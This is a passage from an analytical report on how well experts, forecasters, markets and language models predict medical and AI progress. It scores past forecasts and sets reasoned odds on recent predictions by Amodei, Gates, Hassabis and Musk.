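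*Predicting clinical trial results* (Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin, 2023) reviews five such studies and concludes that individual experts are often uninformative, but that their forecasts often contain a useful signal, especially when combined. In the study of 137 oncologists, combining forecasts improved the score only a little, from 0.29 to 0.25.

### A panel that looked 20 years ahead

Some clinicians have done well over much longer periods. In 2001, panels of doctors and scientists discussed possible advances in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease and voted on the chance that each would be in widespread use within 20 years. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reports how new panels graded the forecasts after 17 years. The graders called 15 of the 17 forecasts correct or roughly correct.

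The grading was lenient. Some graders had sat on the original panels, and a forecast that an advance was unlikely counted as nearly correct if the advance hadn't happened but research continued. The panels' probabilities are more informative than the grades. The Alzheimer's panel gave each of five advances a 30% or 40% chance, and the graders expected none to arrive by 2021. If none did, the panel's Brier score is 0.13, which is good. The heart panel wrongly predicted with certainty that magnetic resonance scans would replace a common test in which doctors thread a tube to the heart.

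Both panels did better than most individual experts who published forecasts around the same time. One article from 2000 predicted that replacement hearts, mechanical or from pigs, would be commonplace by 2009. The panels may have been cautious because of their procedure, which included a literature search, a day of discussion and a median vote, or because of who was chosen. But the panels missed three important advances, including a way to replace heart valves without open surgery. Shekelle and Goldman suspect this was because the heart panel had no specialist in such procedures.

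### Specialists and trained forecasters

*Long range subjective probability* describes Philip Tetlock's early research, in which specialists forecast events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock found that knowing a field well gave them little advantage. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins warns against concluding that experts are useless. Non-experts did worse, and simple statistical rules beat both groups.

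Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants. The project beat a prediction market of professional analysts who had access to classified information by 25% or 30%, according to a source quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The percentages apparently refer to lower Brier scores, and by the same measure teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

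Not all of that advantage comes from the superforecasters themselves. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes one of the project's results to its best method of combining forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions with about equal accuracy. Neither group's members, taken individually, beat a rule that simply extended the current trend.

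In the laboratory study, superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the novices with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. But the groups were small, and a forecasting method that works for elections and wars may not work for drug trials, where the outcome depends on undiscovered facts about the body.

### Whether AI experts predict AI better

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when general, human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. People often cite this as evidence that AI researchers have no special insight into the future of their field.

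Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about expert and non-expert predictions rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the same person could appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

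Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by group.

| Group | Expected it in 10 to 25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed in optimism, but the table doesn't measure accuracy. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it. The 2016 AI Impacts survey is better evidence of accuracy. The researchers surveyed got the overall pace about right but did little better than a base rate.

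### Language models as forecasters

Language models trained on the medical literature might predict study results better than experts do. In a test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with its result altered, and had to pick the real one. The models were right 81.4% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*.

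The task is much harder without a choice of two answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, many of which required a number or an explanation. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging when their answers could be trusted. They were right about 5% of the time on results they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on results they thought were highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are older than the best ones of late 2026.

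Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested whether newer models could predict which phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. On 675 past trials, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 92% of the time. But the trial records revealed some of the outcomes, because the number of patients listed for a stopped trial is the number recruited before it stopped. The models had also memorized many trials, and could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials from the design alone, without the title.

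Fezzi then used 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended, and hid the patient numbers. The four models now ranked trials correctly 57% to 72% of the time. The top figure is higher than the investigators' 64% for recruitment, although the questions and trials differ. Completing a trial is also different from succeeding, since lack of benefit was a cited reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the main sample. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave probabilities of 0% or 100% for most past trials, and its Brier score was worse than that of the base rate.

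### Financial stake

Accenture's errors all made AI look like a better investment, possibly because companies gain when investors and customers believe their forecasts. The trial studies offer some support for this explanation, since investigators were too optimistic about their own trials but oncologists judging other people's trials were not.

However, when Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues had 71 neurologists forecast three trials for *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), those who had helped run a trial were about as accurate as those who hadn't. Three trials is a tiny sample. But about three-quarters of the trials in the larger study of investigators had no commercial sponsor, so money can't explain most of the optimism found there, though pride and career hopes might.

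It also matters whether people with a stake in a prediction exaggerate or believe what they say. Nimbus's founders probably believed their over-optimistic timetable, since it was their own plan and not a public prediction. A researcher could test for exaggeration by asking executives the same question in public and in private, and paying them for accuracy in private. If the private forecasts were much less optimistic, the executives were exaggerating in public. If the cause were ignorance of hospitals or bad arithmetic, the private forecasts would be just as optimistic.

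### Distance from clinical work

Hinton blamed his mistaken prediction partly on a narrow idea of what radiologists do. Obermeyer and Emanuel, both physicians, made more careful predictions the same year Hinton made his.

Yet being close to the work often didn't improve forecasts. Schwartz was a physician when he made his failed forecast in 1970, and the investigators knew their own trials better than anyone. The virologists had done the laboratory tasks themselves but expected 30% of novices to succeed even without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, those identified as specialists scored 0.44 on whether five experiments would replicate, and more general experts scored 0.38. The gap is small, and none of the five replications succeeded, so optimistic forecasts scored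 worse.

A good experiment would be to ask AI researchers and clinicians the same questions, after giving half of the AI researchers a detailed account of a week's work in a hospital department. If distance from clinical work is the problem, the account should change the researchers' forecasts about adoption and jobs but hardly affect those about test scores. It should also have little effect on the forecasts of a founder who is trying to impress investors.

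### Failing to multiply the steps

Gibson's prediction of 100 drugs is the clearest example, because even at the success rate he hoped for, Recursion would have needed to run far more trials than it could.

Multiplying probabilities helps only if each one is realistic. The investigators' average forecasts imply a 0.60 × 0.79 × 0.72, or about 34%, chance that a trial succeeds, recruits fully and closes on time. The observed rates imply 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.13, or about 2%, and most of the error was in the separate forecasts. The real figures would differ because the three events are related and the rates come from different sets of trials.

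To learn which mistake people make, a researcher could ask them for the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps succeed, and separately for the probability of the final result. If their final probability is higher than the product of the step probabilities, they failed to multiply. If the two match but the step probabilities are too high, the error has another cause, perhaps a stake in the outcome or ignorance of the work.

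Thinking in steps can also make forecasts too pessimistic. In June 2020, Kimmelman and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts about COVID-19. According to Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*, the experts' average best guess was that the first large trial would report in March 2021 and that the public could get a vaccine in autumn 2021. The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a model built on expert interviews, put the chance of success by the end of April 2021 at only 50%. Superforecasters also started too low, though UnHerd (2020) reported that they had reached 70% by September and 98% by December.

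Large trials succeeded in November 2020, and all American adults were eligible for a vaccine by late April 2021. US officials, who had a political stake, had predicted early 2021, which was closer than the independent experts' forecasts. Governments had paid for factories before the trials ended, so steps that normally follow one another overlapped. Many companies were also developing vaccines at once, and only one had to succeed. If five vaccines each have an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

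### What gets in the way of a fair comparison

The 13 predictions can't separate these explanations, because founders gave dates for their own drugs, while clinicians predicted what their colleagues would use. If founders had forecast telemedicine and clinicians had forecast Recursion's output, the table by predictor might look very different. Predictors can only be compared fairly if they all answer the same questions, as they do in the forecasting tournaments.

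Predictions that failed famously are also easier to find than correct ones that were forgotten. Hinton's remark accounts for two of the seven failures, and six of the other 11 predictions came true.

Cautious forecasts are often too vague to score. Dreyer's and Gans's forecasts about radiologists and Kraus's about Watson all look right today, but none was a firm claim with a deadline. Counting them would raise the score of those who predicted little change from two out of two to five out of five. That would still overstate the value of caution, because it would leave out the doubts about how well AI would do on tests. Superforecasters, who are usually careful, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

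## Judging the predictions that are still open

Four technology industry leaders have recently made predictions about medicine that are bolder than almost any of those scored in this report. None is due yet, but a reader can already define each prediction precisely, set a deadline for it and estimate how likely it is to come true.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
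| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 | Ten years after "powerful AI" exists | Outcome |
| Bill Gates, February 2025 | Great medical advice becomes free and commonplace | February 2035 | Adoption |
| Demis Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease could be within reach | April 2035 | Outcome |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | More great robot surgeons than human surgeons | January 2029 | Capability |

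### What each of them said

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted a "compressed 21st century" in which AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. That period starts only when "powerful AI" exists, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" able to do or direct nearly all of a biologist's work. He thought this could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In January 2025 he was firmer, predicting AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Since 2026 is the earliest start he gave, the ten years can't end before 2036, and if powerful AI never arrives, the prediction is void.

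Hassabis spoke to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and CBS News reported that he believes the end of disease "could be within reach in the next decade". The word "could" makes this prediction impossible to score, and so does "within reach", since a cure within reach may still be untested. Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), made the claim stronger.

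Later coverage has made the date less clear. In February 2026, Fortune referred to Hassabis's "15-year timeline", but for the broader aim of using AI to solve "everything else". The blurb for a June 2026 interview, CEO Interviews' *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), repeats "within a decade", which would now mean 2036. Those are the interviewer's words, so they don't count as a new prediction by Hassabis.

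Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on *The Tonight Show* that great doctors are rare today but that with AI, "over the next decade, that will become free, commonplace — great medical advice", according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans "for most things"*. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* reports that when he was asked whether the world would still need humans, he said not for most things, then added, "Well, we'll decide", and gave baseball as an example. His words about medicine concern the supply of advice, which can become free while the number of doctors grows. They do not predict that AI will replace many doctors, although some headlines reported them that way.

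Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, discussed its humanoid robot, Optimus, in a podcast interview published on 6 January 2026 (eWeek, *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans*, 2026). He said that within three years, Optimus robots capable of great surgery would probably outnumber the world's human surgeons (The Independent). He also promised everyone medical care "better than what the President receives right now" (Fortune, 2026).

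### What panels and markets expect

Forecasts about AI drugs are moderate until 2030 and then diverge. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated what share of US spending on recently approved drugs would go to AI-discovered ones. The median expert said 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers for the first two dates but said 45% for 2040, one of the few questions on which they were more optimistic than the experts.

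These forecasters had the usual trouble with definitions. One asked whether older statistical methods count as AI. Another argued that no AI-discovered drug had started phase 3, although zasocitinib was in phase 3 at the time and counts as AI-discovered on a loose definition. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, the sales figure for that year may depend almost entirely on whether the drug is classified as AI-discovered.

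In July 2025, prices on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, implied a 21% chance that the FDA would approve no AI-generated drugs by the end of 2030 and a 47% chance that it would approve one to five. The criterion in *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* is much better than most because it requires AI to have helped design the molecule, not just choose the target.

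Another Manifold market, *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure*, stood at 55% in December 2025. To resolve yes, the FDA must approve a complete cure before 2030 for a condition that afflicts at least a million people and had no cure before. That probability looks far too high. At the usual pace of trials, the cure would almost certainly have to be in human testing already, and it would still face the usual odds of failure. A drug counts as AI-developed if its maker credits AI with "key steps", but it must still meet the other requirements.

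On 5 December 2026, the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median forecast of 2.1% more US physicians in 2030 than in 2025, and 4% more in 2035. The middle half of the 2035 forecast runs from a fall of 5% to a rise of 13%. The median forecast is slow growth for a profession that grew by 3.8% between 2024 and 2025 alone, according to Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as physicians*. The forecasters may therefore expect AI or something else to hold hiring back, but they don't expect mass replacement. In Metaculus' *Physicians*, professional forecasters mention growing demand for care, legal accountability and patients' wish to deal with a person.

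Gates's actual prediction is much more likely to come true than the headline version. Anyone with a phone can already get free medical advice from a chatbot, and by 2026 AI was beating generalist doctors on written cases, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether the advice will be "great". One fair test would be whether, in a randomized trial, people who consult a free chatbot take the right next step at least as often as people who see a family doctor. A probability of around 80% that this happens by February 2035 seems reasonable. A stricter test would require software to take over decisions that now need a doctor's signature. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?* was November 2046, based on 26 forecasters.

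### Setting odds on Musk's robot surgeons

The wording leaves open whether the robots must be at work in hospitals. The criterion below doesn't require it, which favours Musk:

> By 6 January 2029, published results from human patients had shown that Optimus, with no person controlling it, performed several major operations at least as well as experienced surgeons. Tesla had built more robots capable of this than there were surgeons in the world.

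The world has somewhat more than a million surgeons. Four things have to happen for the prediction to come true, and the reader needs to know the probability of each one *given that the earlier ones have happened*.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Some robot operates on a person without human control | 25% |
| Optimus is one of the robots that do so | 20% |
| Optimus matches experienced surgeons on several major operations | 10% |
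| Tesla has built more than a million capable robots | 20% |

The first figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first fully autonomous surgery or procedure be performed* (2023). In June 2025 its forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that this would happen by February 2029, with a median date of July 2032. A year later the median had moved only to May 2032. A minor procedure would also count, so 25% is a generous estimate for Musk's prediction.

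The other three figures are guesses supported by some evidence. Robots built for surgery are well ahead of Optimus. Medical Brief reports that a research robot called SRT-H made no errors in its test operations in 2025, though it was slower than a surgeon. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from ESCRS, reports that an AI-guided robot for cataract surgery has been through a first trial in people. Matching good surgeons takes more than one success, because complications can appear months after an operation.

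On production, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software can be copied, but somebody has to build every robot. Two weeks after the podcast, Musk expected an "agonizingly slow" start for Optimus, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*. His earlier dates for the robot don't inspire confidence either. According to The Independent, he suggested in 2022 that production models could arrive the next year, and by 2024 the target for selling them was 2026.

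Multiplying the four chances gives 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. This estimate is rough, but the conclusion holds even if all four chances are doubled, which raises the result only to 1.6%. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan reached the same conclusion without calculating the odds, telling The Independent that widespread robotic surgery of this kind would be "impossible for many, many years".

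#### Revising the odds after news

In July 2026, two humanoid robots completed two operations in a preclinical trial, a world first, according to the UC San Diego Contextual Robotics Institute (2026). To revise a probability after such news, a reader can use Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this news if the prediction will come true}}{\text{chance of this news if it will fail}}$$

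Surgeons controlled these robots remotely, so the experiment is evidence that humanoid hands are good enough, but almost no evidence about software. The robots weren't Tesla's either. Such news is only a little more likely if Musk is right than if he is wrong. If it is twice as likely, the probability that he is right rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the headline sounds like confirmation.

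If Optimus operates on patients in a trial with no human control in 2027, the prediction's probability would rise from 0.1% to 2%. Such a trial would be almost certain by then if the prediction is on course, but would have only about a 5% chance if the prediction is going to fail (0.25 × 0.20 from the table). It is therefore about 20 times as likely in the first case, which raises the probability about 20-fold. Multiplying the two steps that would remain in the table gives the same 2% (0.10 × 0.20). The prediction would still be unlikely because Tesla would have to prove the robot's skill and build a million of them in a year or so.

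### Setting odds on Amodei's compressed century

Nobody measures biological progress in years, so this criterion needs a stand-in. Cancer deaths can serve because they are well recorded and Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, lists the elimination of most cancers among the advances Amodei imagines. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991. Another 50 years at that pace would roughly halve the current rate.

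> Within ten years of the start date, the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer had fallen by at least half.

This is generous to Amodei because it uses 50 years instead of 100, ten years instead of five, and only one disease. On a looser reading, he meant only laboratory discoveries, but then nobody could score the prediction.

The start date also needs a criterion. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most of its members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. That definition is close enough to "powerful AI" to use here. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this agreement by 2050, so the prediction could stay open until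 2060. Amodei expects a much earlier start, but that is a separate prediction and doesn't affect the odds below.

| Step, once powerful AI exists | Chance |
|---|---|
| Within about four years, AI finds treatments or tests good enough to halve cancer deaths | 40% |
| Enough of them pass trials and win approval in about three more years | 30% |
| They reach most patients soon enough to halve the death rate by year ten | 40% |

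Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. This method can give too low an estimate when many attempts run at once, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei expects "massive parallelization" from AI, so someone who finds that persuasive could reasonably say 15%.

Panels and crowds disagree about such claims. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts in mid-2026 forecast US life expectancy in 2100, assuming that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. Their median was 95 years, about 16 more than in 2023. Life expectancy rose 13 years over the equally long period from 1946 to 2023. So even with rapid AI progress, these experts expect it to rise only about 1.2 times as fast as before, whereas Amodei's prediction implies a factor of at least five for biology. The comparison is a little unfair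 to him, since each extra year of life may be harder to gain than the last.

The same experts expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and to 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Many doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Some thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

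Metaculus users were more hopeful in January 2025, when 49 of them gave a 35% chance of "yes" on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension*. But in an October 2024 snapshot of Barnett's *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?*, the median of 18 forecasts was 58, barely above today's 50 or so a year. Fitting 50 years of approvals into ten would take about 250 a year. The two forecasts are compatible only if most of these forecasters expect AGI to arrive too late to affect approvals in 2035.

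The easiest way to judge news about Amodei's prediction is to work out which step it affects. Suppose Congress lets the FDA approve any cancer drug after one year-long trial, provided the benefit is large. That mainly affects the second step. If the chance of that step rises from 30% to 50%, the total rises from about 5% to 8%. A better AI model would instead raise the chance of the first step, but even if that step became certain, the total would be only 12%. For this prediction, news about trials and hospitals therefore matters more than news about models.

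### Whether the old misses still matter

Those estimates are based on the past record, but AI in 2026 is improving far faster than the systems earlier forecasters had in mind. MYCIN used hand-written rules, Watson for Oncology repeated the judgement of about two dozen doctors, and most radiology software looked for one finding at a time. A critic can fairly argue that their failures are weak evidence about systems that do much of a scientist's job.

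Recent results support the critic. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and matched top virologists on a test much sooner than most forecasters had expected. Some forecasters have since raised their expectations. In summer 2025, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected AI to be a "technology of the decade" by 2040, comparable to credit cards. When the same people answered again in spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

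Amodei made a version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that biologists should imagine AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments as well as analysing data, and that those who doubt AI think only of the analysis. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or method, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talent could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. His evidence is that the same few people make many of these discoveries, and that some came decades later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

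The critic is right about capability. A forecaster in December 2026 should give little weight to what earlier software could not do and much more to current test results.

But most of the steps in the two tables aren't about capability, and for those the old record is still relevant. Trials got longer while computers became vastly more powerful, averaging 83.1 months in 2008–13 and 89.8 months in 2014–18, according to figures cited by OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio has a stake in the argument because its business is built around this bottleneck, but anyone can check the number of approvals.

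#### Could much better drugs shorten the trials?

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Sample-size calculations support this. Suppose 40% of patients with some cancer die within a year. A trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts this to 35%, but only about 30 in each group if the drug cuts it to 10%. Slow recruitment is one of the main reasons trials take so long, so trials of drugs that work this well would be much shorter.

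A trial that measures deaths within a year still has to last a year after the last patient joins. The same constraint applies to rentosertib's phase 3 trial, and testing a drug meant to slow ageing would take much longer unless scientists find an early sign that reliably predicts the benefit. Amodei accepts that some delay is unavoidable and puts it at about a year for a very good drug. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months. They had unusual advantages, including public money, tens of thousands of volunteers and a virus that infected people quickly enough to give an answer within months, whereas trials for cancer and Alzheimer's disease take longer to give an answer.

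Regulators could also ask for less evidence. Writers for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) argue that the FDA should match its demands to the remaining uncertainty. They say the agency increasingly accepts that some drugs need no further human efficacy studies because the chemical and pharmacological evidence is already sufficient. But they insist on a clinical trial for a new kind of Alzheimer's drug whose target hasn't been validated in people, and Amodei's prediction depends mostly on drugs like this.

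Health services adopt some technologies faster than others. NHS trusts missed their deadline for going digital, but British family doctors took up chatbots quickly. The free medical advice Gates predicted needs only a browser, as those chatbots did. Hospitals would have to buy the robot surgeons Musk predicted, which would also need operating theatres and probably new laws.

#### Evidence that would settle the argument

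| What to measure | The old record still applies if | AI has changed the odds if |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first human trial to approval | It stays at eight to ten years | Several drugs for slow diseases take under five |
| Phase 2 success of AI drugs | It stays at roughly 40%, as in the early results, or falls | It exceeds 50% over 100 or more programs |
| Rules for drugs with new targets | The FDA still requires full trials | It approves one on a small trial or a simulation |
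| New drugs approved each year | About 50 | More than 100, several years running |

In December 2025, Manifold traders gave a 27% chance that by 2034 regulators will approve a drug that never went through human trials, which would be a radical change in the rules. The page *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* lists this as a related market.

The first row of the table will be easy to misread. Of the drugs that enter trials in 2026, the fastest will be approved first, so the average time to approval among those approved by 2030 will look short whether or not AI has helped. The fair comparison is between the share of all drugs entering trials in a given year that have reached phase 3 or approval after, say, four years, and the same share for drugs that entered trials in 2016. The two shares could begin to differ by about 2030, well before Amodei's ten years are up.
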